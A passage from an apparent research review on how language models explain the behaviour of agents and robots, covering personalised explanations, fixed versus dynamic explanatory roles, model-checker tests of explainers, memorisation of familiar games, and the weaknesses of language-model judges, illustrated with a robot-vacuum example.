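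Two of the examples also don't match their prompts. In one, the home has postponed the irrigation because rain is forecast, but the explanation to Carolina, the user, is that rain is coming and "You can skip the scheduled watering by updating the settings in the system." This suggests that the watering will go ahead unless she acts. In the other, the prompt attributes a false alarm to a motion-detection error, but the explanation attributes it to movement and doesn't mention an error, so a reader might check the garden instead of the sensor.

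The reported evaluations don't measure such mismatches. Thirty raters, who didn't know which method had produced each text, scored explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, usefulness and fit to the situation. The fine-tuned model averaged 4.6 for fit, compared with 3.5 for ordinary GPT-3.5 given the same prompt and 2.7 for GPT-3.5 given only a description of the action. The last prompt lacked the event and the logs as well as the user's profile, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of personalisation.

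In a separate questionnaire, 118 people rated five explanations, and 55.2 percent of their ratings were positive, 22.9 percent neutral and 21.9 percent negative. They all read the same texts regardless of age or experience, so the questionnaire can't show whether adapting an explanation to its reader helps. Peña-Cáceres acknowledges that the system has no specific mechanism to detect or reduce hallucinations.

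### One event, two listeners

An explainer should be free to change its wording and choice of details to suit the listener. When the vacuum returns to its base with a full bin, a newcomer might read, "The vacuum stopped halfway through the kitchen and went back to its base. The container that collects the dust was full. The base empties it, so you don't need to do anything." For an experienced owner, "Bin full, so it docked at 14:10 with half the kitchen left" would be enough.

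| | Newcomer | Experienced owner | May it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | What the base does | The time and the floor left | Yes |
| Vocabulary | "The container that collects the dust" | "Bin", "docked" | Yes |
| Order | What happened, then why | Why, then what happened | Yes |
| Stated cause | The bin was full | The bin was full | No |

Two readers given differently worded explanations should make the same predictions about what the agent would do in a changed situation, such as an empty bin or a charged battery. If their predictions differ, the explanations differ in content as well as wording.

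The choice of detail and vocabulary can also change which cause an explanation conveys. The experienced owner might like to know that the battery was at 35 percent, but mentioning it alongside the full bin could make it look like a second reason. And when a hair blocks the sensor of an empty bin, the newcomer's simpler explanation is false, so the explainer would have to mention the sensor to both readers.

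*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that identifies the cause of an action before adapting the explanation to the listener, so that the adaptation doesn't change the cause. The system uses templates rather than a language model. In the paper's example, Bob has set a rule that mutes the office kitchen's television during nearby meetings. The system compares the rules with the log to find which one fired, then chooses how much to tell each person. Bob is told that a meeting is going on and the television was playing. His colleague Alice is also told what the rule is. Dana, a guest, is told only that Bob set up a rule and that it has fired, because the system reveals less to guests.

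All three explanations are true, and they agree on the cause. But Dana can't tell from hers that the muting is related to a meeting, so she can't predict when it will happen again.

### Where adaptation can go wrong

Dana's explanation is vague, but leaving out a cause to keep an explanation simple can also mislead. If the bin is full and the battery is at 12 percent, mentioning only the bin will lead the owner to think that emptying it would have kept the vacuum cleaning. The low battery would still have sent the vacuum home.

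*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions in a related setting, where a system writes personalised explanations of predictions about diabetes and loan defaults. A program checks whether each text mentions every feature that changes in a counterfactual example, such as one where the predicted risk is lower. When the system couldn't check and rewrite its texts, 80 to 95 percent of them passed, depending on the model and the task. This rose to 97 to 99 percent when it could. The study didn't include texts written for a general reader for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the omissions came from the personalisation.

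A system's record of what the user knows can also be wrong, and the system may keep acting on the mistake. The memory that Gebellí and colleagues use records what the robot has explained, whether or not the user understood it. If a nurse doesn't understand an explanation and asks again the next day, the system treats the explanation as fresh in her memory and is likely to give her a shorter one. *SmartEx* has a similar problem. When a user asks about the same event for the third time or more within three months, it shows only the version that Dana got. In Gebellí and colleagues' system, if the robot's first explanation was wrong, the memory also stores the error as something the user knows, and later explanations may build on it.

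*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that models with access to a user's past conversations sometimes gave false answers that matched what the user had said before. In a test where small language models played students learning facts from larger ones, the students were on average 10.5 percent less accurate when their teacher had access to a user's history. The study used general knowledge questions and fairly small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to explanations of agents. Still, if an owner keeps complaining about the vacuum's battery, a model could plausibly cite the battery in its explanations even when the battery wasn't the cause.

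Rewriting can also add a reason. In the explanation architecture, the second model gets the first explanation, the user's remembered statements and an instruction about length, but not the robot context. The prompt tells it to adapt the text "without changing its core idea" and to refer to the user's knowledge only when there is a very clear connection. Suppose the robot didn't pick up the apple because it hadn't seen it, and the user remembers that some objects are out of reach. The second model might write, "As you know, I can't reach everything on the table," and it would have no log to check for the real cause.

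The only error rate Gebellí and colleagues report for such changes comes from reading a tenth of the texts, and Peña-Cáceres reports none. The program that Vineis and colleagues use would catch a wrong number or a missing feature, but it might miss an added reason that mentions no number or feature. But the explanation architecture produces a text both before and after the rewriting, so a checker could compare the causes in the two and give the user the original when they differ.

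## Assigning explanatory roles while the system runs

One model rewords an explanation, and another compares the versions before and after rewording. Both tasks depend on who the explanation is for. A designer can assign the roles and specify the audience in advance, or the system can determine them each time someone asks a question.

### What "role assignment" can mean

Researchers use the term for three different decisions:

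- who the listener is, such as a patient, a relative or a developer
- which model interprets the question, drafts the answer or checks it
- which task each acting agent gets, such as clearing rubble or rescuing victims

Only the listener's role and the models' roles are explanatory roles. Making one agent an engineer in the search-and-rescue game changes the events to be explained, but not who explains them or to whom. Evidence that agents work better when they choose their own tasks is therefore not evidence about explanations.

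Most of the literature on roles concerns agents that act. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine several language models, calls role allocation static if the designers specify the roles before the task starts, and dynamic if the agents select or adjust them during it. One of its static examples uses fixed roles for the stages of software development, while a dynamic one assembles a team to suit the task. According to the survey, static roles keep coordination simple but work poorly in unexpected situations.

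We can use the same distinction for explanatory roles. An assignment is fixed if somebody makes it before the question arrives, and dynamic if the system makes it based on the question or the conversation. Many systems fall in between. Their models have fixed jobs, and a program decides which models to use for each question. This is better described as routing, since no model's job changes.

### Guessing who is asking

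In *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025), a robot for retirement homes infers the listener's role from the wording of a question. Its explanations come from a causal log, where each row lists an event and the conditions that led to it. For example, the robot offered Alberto cognitive therapy because it had recognised him, he had a session that day and it was the right time. The robot fills in these rows from its behaviour tree, the program that specifies when it should switch activities.

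The listed causes are therefore conditions that the program checked, which makes this log much better evidence than a record of actions alone. But the method needs a program with explicit conditions, and a neural network policy would have none to copy into the log.

Suppose a visitor asks, "Why did my father, Alberto, have cognitive therapy today?" The system then takes these steps:

1. A classifier matches the question to one of 25 types of event, here the start of cognitive therapy.
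2. A second classifier assigns the asker one of three social roles: family member, resident or technician.
3. A program finds the latest row for that event and Alberto, and reads off the causes.
4. It replaces each cause with a handwritten phrase and joins the phrases into a sentence.
5. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gets this sentence, the question and the role, and compresses them into an answer.

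The visitor reads that the robot recognised their father, knew he had a session that day and offered him the activity on its screen. The listener's role can change while this system runs, but the models keep the same roles throughout.

Galeas and colleagues trained the event classifier on 20 questions per event and the role classifier on about 40 per role. Half came from people at a retirement home in Málaga, and ChatGPT generated the rest as variations. To test the role classifier, 30 people each wrote one question in each role. The classifier correctly labeled 27 of the 30 family questions, 24 of the resident questions and 25 of the technician questions, or 84 percent overall. The paper's conclusion gives 79 percent, which doesn't match these counts. The event classifier was right for all twelve questions in the user evaluation, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on other new questions.

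For the user evaluation, the same 30 people saw four versions of the answer to each of the twelve questions and picked the one they preferred:

| What the language model received | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Logged causes | 6.4% |
| Causes and question | 5.6% |
| Causes and role | 16.1% |
| Causes, question and role | 71.9% |

The combination of question and role clearly won, but the percentages may exaggerate how much better it was, because when people can pick only one answer, a small difference in wording can decide nearly every vote. For "Why did you detect my father Jose?", nobody chose the version written from the causes and the question, which explains that Jose was in front of the robot, the room was well lit and his face was in the database. The version that also used the role gives the same three reasons in almost the same words, and 24 people chose it.

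People's preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that it is true. All 30 people preferred an answer in which the robot offered Alberto the menu because he "had not eaten yet", although the log recorded only that he hadn't ordered. Another question was why the robot was moving around "my father's room". The log contained only a finished request, a message to the therapist and a move to random places in some area. In the answer that 26 people preferred, the robot was in the father's room after helping with his request, and might remind him about his medication. The room came from the question, and the language model added the medication.

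Most of the participants worked in an electronics department at the University of Málaga and only imagined being residents or relatives. Galeas and colleagues plan a trial in a retirement home and say that real residents and relatives should test the explanations.

### One question through a planning system

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) divides explanation among several language models. The system helps people plan when they can't achieve all their goals. In the paper's running example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but the match and the cooking are both in the evening.

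An ordinary program, rather than a language model, works out which goals are incompatible. It looks for conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable together. A correction is a minimal set of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve all the others. In the example, the only conflict is {dinner, match}, and the corrections are {dinner} and {match}.

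Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A model called the question translator classifies this as a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner. The interface shows the parent how the system understood the question, and the program calculates

answer = smallest sets R ∖ F, where R is a correction and R ∩ Q = ∅

Here Q is the goal in the question and F contains the goals that the current plan doesn't achieve. Both are {dinner}. The answer is {match}, the only correction that leaves dinner in place. A second model, the explanation translator, turns this into "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

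The other models are needed less often. If the parent mentions a new goal, a goal translator turns it into a logical formula that the program can use. A question suggester offers up to three clickable questions, which Fouilhé and colleagues added because people in a pilot study struggled to think of their own. Follow-up questions about an earlier answer go straight to the explanation translator, without a new calculation. So the models have fixed jobs, and routing determines which ones are used. The listener's role is fixed too, because the prompts specify plain language for everybody. The answers cover what is possible and don't explain how the planner found its plan.

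In the user study, 66 people used this system and 65 used an interface with preset questions and template answers. Both used the same calculations. Each person had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities with 224 conflicts, and earned a bonus for a plan with a high total value.

| | Language models | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best plan (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
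| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

People who used the language models gave significantly higher ratings on two questions about how helpful the explanations were, but their plans were not significantly better. They asked half as many questions, partly because a single question, such as "Can I enforce any other goals?", could start a separate calculation for each remaining goal. On average, their questions led to about 42 calculations.

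In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans (r = 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. This could mean that conversation helps those who use it, or that people who try harder both ask more and plan better. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations of this kind helped.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type of question and the goal correctly in 91 of them. They didn't measure whether the final explanations were correct.

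### Three audiences for one prediction

A third system, in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), writes explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It explains a statistical model's predictions of whether somebody has diabetes or is likely to have a stroke. A standard method called SHAP scores how much each feature, such as age or weight, raised or lowered the prediction. The model isn't an agent, so it has no policy or trajectory, and readers have no next action to predict.

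The system puts the prediction and the scores on a card that never changes. For each audience, one model plans the text, another writes it and a third reviews it against the card. In one case, the draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had lowered the score. The reviewer sent the draft back to the writer. It can also send a draft back to the planner, and each text can be revised twice. This example doesn't establish whether such reviews make explanations of agents more faithful.

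Three language models that the system doesn't use (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) compared its texts with those of competing systems. They ranked its texts first for clinicians and patients, and third for data scientists, behind two simpler systems that used only a single prompt with a description of the reader. The judges agreed poorly with one another about the texts for clinicians. Fifteen people, five for each audience, also rated the system's texts and mostly found them clear, but they didn't see any from the competing systems.

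The judges preferred the patient versions, but adapting an explanation can make it less clear or accurate about how features affected the prediction. When another model read the patient versions, it recovered the correct direction of a feature's effect only 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the single prompts. Some of this gap may reflect vague wording rather than errors. The system also moved features that a patient can change, such as weight, up the list by about 0.6 places on average. Musicco and colleagues intended this, but a patient who reads the list as a ranking of influence could overestimate how much weight affected the prediction.

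In all three systems, the models keep the same jobs throughout:

| System | Listener's role | Models' roles | What the system decides as it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeas and colleagues | Dynamic, inferred from each question | Fixed | Who is asking and which log entry applies |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Fixed, one kind of reader | Fixed | Which models take part |
| Musicco and colleagues | Fixed, three given audiences | Fixed | Whether to revise, and which models do it |

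### Misjudged listeners and misread questions

The robot's role classifier was wrong for 14 of the 90 questions, mostly because it confused residents with technicians. These errors shouldn't change the logged causes, because the role doesn't affect which row the program retrieves. A misclassified resident would get the right reasons, but in vocabulary meant for someone else. The classifier also has no category for nurses, so it assigns them one of its three roles unless its confidence is too low.

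Misjudging the listener's role matters more if that role determines what the system may reveal, as in *SmartEx*, which tells guests less than colleagues. Anyone who mentions "my father Alberto" will probably get the family version, which reveals that he has cognitive therapy. Galeas and colleagues suggest electronic ID badges as an additional check. They also warn against mentioning sensitive information, such as a resident's cognitive fitness, where others can hear it.

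Misreading the question is worse, because it can produce an accurate explanation of a different event. If the event classifier picks the wrong event, the program retrieves the wrong row, and the explanation matches that row. Even when the classifier picks the right event, the program may retrieve the wrong occasion, because it always takes the latest match. A relative who asks in the evening about the robot's morning visit may get the reasons for its afternoon visit. Showing how the system interpreted the question, as the planning system does, gives the listener a chance to notice the mistake.

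### Conditions that disappear at a handover

Each time one component passes its result to the next, a qualification can get lost. When somebody asked the robot why it had been interacting with Pedro, the program found no matching row. It passed on the text "The robot has not seen the person," which turned a missing record into a claim about what the robot saw.

The language model also dropped qualifications. In the menu example, the log showed that the robot had just ended Alberto's therapy, but one of the handwritten phrases covers two possibilities, that he had no therapy scheduled that day or that he had just completed it. Galeas and colleagues print twelve answers to this question, and four of them wrongly state that he had no therapy that day, leaving out the second possibility. None of the three answers the model wrote when given both the question and the role makes this mistake.

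In the planning system, an answer's conditions can depend on the type of question. "Can I cook dinner?" assumes that the parent won't give up anything already in the plan, so the template answer is "It is not possible," which is true only as long as the match stays. If the question translator mistook the parent's "how" question for a "can" question, the parent might conclude that cooking dinner was impossible, when cancelling the match would make room for it. Fouilhé and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the explanation translator both the conflicts and the corrections, whatever the question, so it has a chance to restore a missing condition.

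### One mistake, several models

Errors can also spread from model to model. Qi and colleagues warn that one invented fact or misdirected message can cause a chain of failures that hides where the problem began. Suppose a hair lies across the robot vacuum's bin sensor, and the log wrongly records a full bin. One model drafts "the bin was full", a second checks this against the log and approves it, and a third rewords it for the owner. All three models agree, but they relied on the same faulty reading.

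Models with the same weaknesses can also make the same mistakes. All the models in the planning system are copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts, so if one tends to misread a phrase, the others probably do too. Musicco and colleagues use Google's Gemma to review texts by Alibaba's Qwen, partly to avoid this kind of bias. But both models read the same card, so an error on the card would reach all three audiences, and the reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

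Suppose a drafting model makes a mistake in 10 percent of its explanations. If a checker misses one in five of those mistakes, 2 percent of the explanations will still be wrong. If the checker shares the drafter's weaknesses and misses four in five, 8 percent will still be wrong. None of these three studies measured how often its models made the same mistake, so we don't know which case is closer to reality.

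### Fixed and dynamic roles have not been compared

None of the three studies isolates the benefit of dynamic over fixed roles. Galeas and colleagues come closest by comparing answers written with and without the listener's role. But the classifier identified the role correctly for every question in that comparison. The comparison therefore tests whether knowing the role helps, not whether the system should infer it from each question. The planning study changed the whole interface at once, including the suggested questions and the freedom to type. Musicco and colleagues compare their three models with single prompts, but the audience was fixed in both cases.

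A direct test would keep the log, the questions and the language model the same, and vary only how the robot determines the listener's role. The robot could assume that everyone is a resident, read the role from a badge, or infer it from the question. The test should measure whether listeners can predict what the robot would do in changed situations, as well as which answers they prefer.

Inferring the listener's role might not be more accurate than always assuming the listener is a resident. In a test with equal numbers of questions for each role, the classifier was right for 80 percent of the residents' questions and 87 percent of the others. If residents ask more than about 81 percent of the questions in a real home, always assuming a resident would be right more often than the classifier.

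## Testing explainers where the right answer is known

Galeas and colleagues could count their role classifier's mistakes because they knew which role each test question came from. Researchers rarely have known correct answers to check explanations against. Nobody has a record of the true reason a neural network turned left, so most studies ask people or another language model to rate the explanations.

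Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. Zhang and colleagues made one by writing the rules that their search-and-rescue agents followed, but this works only for agents whose rules are simple enough to write by hand. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) instead computes exact answers from a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings.

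### Exact answers from a model checker

The description lists every state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state. A program called a model checker uses it to calculate three quantities:

- V(s) is the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching the goal from state s.
- Q(s, a) is the same probability if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible.
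- D(s) is the lowest achievable probability of ending up somewhere unsafe.

Suppose our robot vacuum is in a slippery passage that is two tiles long. Its base is just past the east end, a staircase opens on the north side of the second tile, and everything else is wall. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and slips to either side 10 percent of the time each. If the vacuum hits a wall, it stays where it is. These are its options on the second tile:

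| Move | Intended result (80%) | Slips (10% each) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Hits the wall | Base, first tile | 1.0 |
| East | Base | Stairs, wall | 0.9 |
| West | First tile | Stairs, wall | 0.9 |
| North | Stairs | Base, first tile | 0.2 |

The best move is to push against the south wall, because the vacuum can't slip down the stairs from there and will eventually slide into its base. V is therefore 1. The stairs are a dead end, where V is 0. The second tile is a bottleneck, or unavoidable state, for a vacuum that starts on the first tile, because every route to the base passes through it. The model checker identifies bottlenecks by turning a state into a trap and calculating whether the agent can still reach the goal.

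Gross and Spieker ask language models ten types of question. Some are about which action is best or worst in a state, or how all the actions rank. Others are about how likely success is, which of two states is safer, or whether a group of states contains a dead end or a bottleneck. The models reply in a fixed format, so a program can grade the answers.

To find hard cases, Gross and Spieker give every case a difficulty score. For the best action, it is

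difficulty = 1 − (number of best actions ÷ number of available actions)

The vacuum has one best action out of four, so its score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With two equally good actions, it would be 0.5. The score reflects how hard it is to guess the best action by chance, but not how misleading the situation is. It would still be 0.75 if the best action were to drive straight to the base, which a language model would probably find easier.

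### Three models and a random guesser

The test covered seven environments: a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, two classic puzzles (a river crossing and measuring water with jugs), a delivery task, share trading, job scheduling and the control of a dam. Averaging the results over the environments gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | Cases chosen for difficulty | Cases chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
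| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, clearly did best. Choosing difficult cases made almost no difference to it or to Gemma 4.

Gross and Spieker conclude that Gemma 3, a very small model, did worse than guessing on the difficult cases, but this result is less reliable than it looks. In four environments, every model and even the random guesser scored exactly 0 or 1 on the two types of question that compare the prospects or safety of two states. A random guesser would almost never score exactly 0 or 1 on the planned 20 cases, so each of these scores probably comes from a single case. Without these two types of question, Gemma 3 averages 0.49 and the random guesser 0.47.

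The program seems to have given partial credit, because random answers scored about 0.54 on average when the question asked for an exact probability. The paper is therefore wrong to describe 0.85 as meaning that 85 percent of the answers were right.

The hardest questions were whether a group of states contains a dead end (0.59), which action is worst (0.60) and whether a group contains a bottleneck (0.63). These averages include the random guesser. Qwen3.5 alone averaged 0.76 on dead ends in the difficult cases, but only 0.50 in job scheduling and dam control. A model could score 0.50 by always giving the same answer, because half of the groups in these questions contain a dead end. An explainer that can't recognise a dead end will probably blame the vacuum's last move for its fall, even if the fall was already unavoidable three moves earlier.

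### Knowing the environment but not the policy

Gross and Spieker argue that any explanation of a policy consists of claims about the environment, such as that an action is poor or a state is unsafe. If so, an explainer must pass their test to explain any policy faithfully, though passing is not enough to show that it can.

An explainer doesn't always need to know the environment to give a faithful explanation. "It went home because its bin was full" can be faithful even if the explainer has no idea how slippery the floor is. Knowledge of the environment is necessary when an explanation appeals to consequences, as in "it went that way because that was safest". Explainers often make such claims, so the test is still useful, but it measures the knowledge behind explanations and doesn't grade any written explanation.

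The test also checks whether a model can name the best action, but agents often take a different one. V doesn't account for time, and pushing against the south wall takes about 11 moves on average, so a vacuum that had learned to get home quickly would probably drive east. A model that correctly named south as the best move would pass the test, but it might then explain the move east as the safest choice.

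A model checker can also analyse a particular policy. If the vacuum always drives east from the second tile, its chance of getting home is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89, instead of 1. Gross and Spieker mention this extension but test only optimal behaviour. Even then, the answers would describe a policy's consequences and not what triggers its actions.

In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had language models judge possible next moves for an agent that drives a car up a hill. A program graded the judgements against the agent's real moves, and a human reviewer graded them by what made sense. The agent sometimes acted illogically, and the reviewer counted those moves as wrong. The program marked GPT-3.5 right 67 percent of the time, and the reviewer marked it right 60 percent of the time. So even an expert's sense of the right move is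 an unreliable standard for grading predictions of what an agent will do.

### Remembering the game

Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on the water jugs, compared with 0.59 on job scheduling. The puzzles may be easier because they seem to involve no chance. But they are also famous, so the model may have seen their solutions many times in training. An explainer that remembers a game can describe what usually happens in it without reading the log. GPT-4 similarly assumed that an agent in a search-and-rescue game was rescuing, but here the model would be relying on memory of a specific game.

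In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what language models remember about a game from what they read in the evidence. They trained agents on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a popular test game in which a spacecraft must land upright between two markers. They collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 then explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a prompt that included the game's documentation, which produced 546 explanations. For Lunar Lander, the evidence was a record of up to the last 50 steps the agent took, with eight numbers for each state, including position, speed and tilt.

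For the memory test, they disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing the state representation. Each model explained the 44 failures again, which added 132 explanations. GPT-5 graded every explanation on six scales. One was correctness, which it judged by comparing each explanation with one written by a person.

When the game was disguised, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, but their scores on the other scales stayed about the same or improved. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six scales. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues show these differences only in plots and call them relatively modest. They think GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were relying on memorized knowledge of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the record.

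That is possible, but there are other explanations. The name "Lunar Lander" also conveys useful facts, such as which way gravity pulls and what counts as a good landing, so a model that used those facts to interpret the record correctly would also do worse without the name. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations along with the others. The only person who checked the grades was one of the researchers, who reviewed all of them and found them mostly reliable.

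The results of another experiment that disguised names don't fit the idea that DeepSeek-R1 depends less on memory. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave language models 360 new planning problems, then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. A program checked every plan, so no judge was involved.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
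|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |

The disguise lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance the most here. Planning is a different task from explaining, but the comparison suggests that one disguised game can't show whether a model generally relies on the text it is given or on recall from its training data.

Disguises may also fail to hide the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it solved seven fewer problems in the four kinds it recognised and also seven fewer in the four it didn't. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models also often identified a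 disguised game of tic-tac-toe from its rules. A model may recognise a game without mentioning it in its reasoning, so these counts are minimums. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler disguise may not fully suppress what a model remembers.

In a better test, the record would contradict what the model remembers. If somebody swapped the spacecraft's left and right engines, a model that explained a crash from memory would get the direction of the thrust wrong, while one that read the record carefully could get it right.

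### Comparing explanations with the network's inputs

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, use evidence from inside the agent. They trained one neural network to play Lunar Lander and another to play Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. A method called Integrated Gradients then estimated how much each input contributed to an action. It moves all the inputs gradually from a neutral starting point to their real values and tracks how the network's output responds:

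contribution of an input = (real value − starting value) × average sensitivity along the way

Human experts graded the explanations for soundness and fidelity, each from 0 to 2. Soundness measures whether an explanation describes the effects of an action correctly and connects them to the goal. Fidelity measures whether the explanation mentions the inputs that contributed most. For example, if tilt and rotation contributed most, an explanation that mentions only tilt gets 1 for fidelity.

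Each model explained 15 states per game, in three separate runs. The simplest method was a single prompt. A second method had the model criticise, rewrite and score its own explanation in four rounds. A third trained the model on 500 examples per game, written by OpenAI's o1-preview and checked by hand. These are the average soundness scores for Lunar Lander:

| Model | Single prompt | Criticise and rewrite | Trained on examples |
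|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

The two reasoning models made almost no mistakes even with a single prompt, and training on examples made the smallest model nearly as good. The general-purpose models date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The game also seems too easy to distinguish between the strongest explainers.

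Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gained less from rewriting, and much of the problem was its own scoring. When DeepSeek-R1 did the scoring instead, Llama's average rose from 1.00 to 1.45. When DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the criticism, the average rose to 2.00.

The fidelity scores measure faithfulness less well than their name suggests. For Lunar Lander, they were always within 0.2 of the soundness scores, partly because an unsound explanation automatically got 0 for fidelity. More importantly, the prompt already contained the contribution of every input. The explainer had to repeat the important ones in a sensible sentence, so a high score shows that it repeated information from the prompt.

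Those contributions are estimates too, and they depend on the starting value. Suppose the robot vacuum's bin is full, and we apply Integrated Gradients with a full bin as the starting value. The difference between the two values is 0, so the bin's contribution is also 0, however much the policy relies on it. An explanation that correctly gave the full bin as the reason could then get a low fidelity score.

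### When a language model is the judge

Grading by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the experts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored the Lunar Lander explanations, and a majority vote set the final score. On soundness, that score matched the experts' exactly 76.3 percent of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had given the top score to 148 of the 198 explanations. A judge that gave everything the top score would have agreed with them 74.7 percent of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which doesn't match its table.

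The 38 explanations that the experts considered unsound are more informative. The judges caught 66 percent of them and gave 18 percent the top score. They correctly scored only one of the 12 borderline explanations. To get more unsound examples, Belouadah and colleagues planted mistakes in correct explanations. The judges caught 76 of the resulting 95, or 80 percent.

Some mistakes came from wording, such as when the judges rejected "assists rightward movement" because the description of the game said "increases rightward movement". Others came from what Belouadah and colleagues call a fluent partial correctness bias, where a few accurate, well-written statements made the judges overlook vague or missing parts. The second kind matters more here because language models are good at writing fluent text around a partly correct reason.

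In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of mathematical reasoning. They took 450 correct solutions and changed one step in each so that it no longer followed. When three judges were given the earlier steps and the changed step, they caught between 83 and 95 percent of the errors. When given the full solution, they located the changed step only 56 to 68 percent of the time, and they reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the correct solutions.

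The judges were even worse at noticing omissions. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the judges still scored completeness at around 3 out of 4 on average. A judge that overlooks missing steps in a proof may well overlook a missing cause in an explanation of an agent, although such explanations aren't mathematical proofs.

A judge can also miss errors because it isn't given enough information. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a system condenses an agent's log into a report and writes an explanation from the report. A language-model judge then compares the explanation with the report. If the report omits something in the log, the judge can't detect the omission, so people had to check a sample of explanations against the log itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, adds that small changes to a text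 can completely change a judge's verdict.

### Which false explanations get through

We can try these tests on the vacuum in the passage. Suppose its battery is at 35 percent and it drives east from the second tile because its bin is full. Its policy also has an exception that keeps it cleaning when only the last strip of floor is left.

| Faulty explanation | Model checker | Disguised log | Input contributions | Language-model judge |
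|---|---|---|---|---|
| "East is the safest way home" | Can expose the error | Misses it | Miss it | May catch it if told about the stairs and slipping |
| "It slid towards the stairs first", when it didn't | Misses it | May reveal a habit of guessing | Miss it | Likely to catch it if it sees the log |
| "It went to recharge" | Misses it | May reveal a habit of guessing | Can expose it if the estimates are right | Likely to miss it |
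| "A full bin always sends it home" | Misses it | Misses it | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |

The test with the disguised log compares average scores, so it can reveal only a habit. If explanations get worse without the familiar name, the model probably relied on information from the name, but the lower score doesn't identify which explanations are false.

The errors in the last two explanations are the hardest to catch because they are in claims about how the vacuum would behave in other situations. We can check such claims by running the policy in those situations, as Kim and colleagues do with edited states for their Crafter benchmark.

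## Whether readers notice a false explanation

Most people who ask about an agent can't rerun its policy to check the explanation. Someone who reads that a robot vacuum "went to recharge" has only that sentence and a memory of what the vacuum did, so a false explanation will mislead them unless they notice that something is wrong. In a study of 29 participants, mostly university students, Zhang and colleagues tested how well people notice false explanations.

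### Predicting the next move

The participants watched animations of the medic and the engineer in the search-and-rescue game, without knowing which strategy the agents were following. In one task, they predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked any incorrect facts in it and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- a language model's account based on the path through the decision tree
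- a language model's account based on raw records of states and actions
- a template that listed the tests on the path
- a human expert's account

The tree-based explanations helped participants make correct predictions. According to the paper's main text, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with them as with no explanation, 14.2 times as high as with raw-record explanations, and 18.1 times as high as with the template. The much larger ratio for raw-record explanations than for no explanation suggests that raw-record explanations did worse than none.

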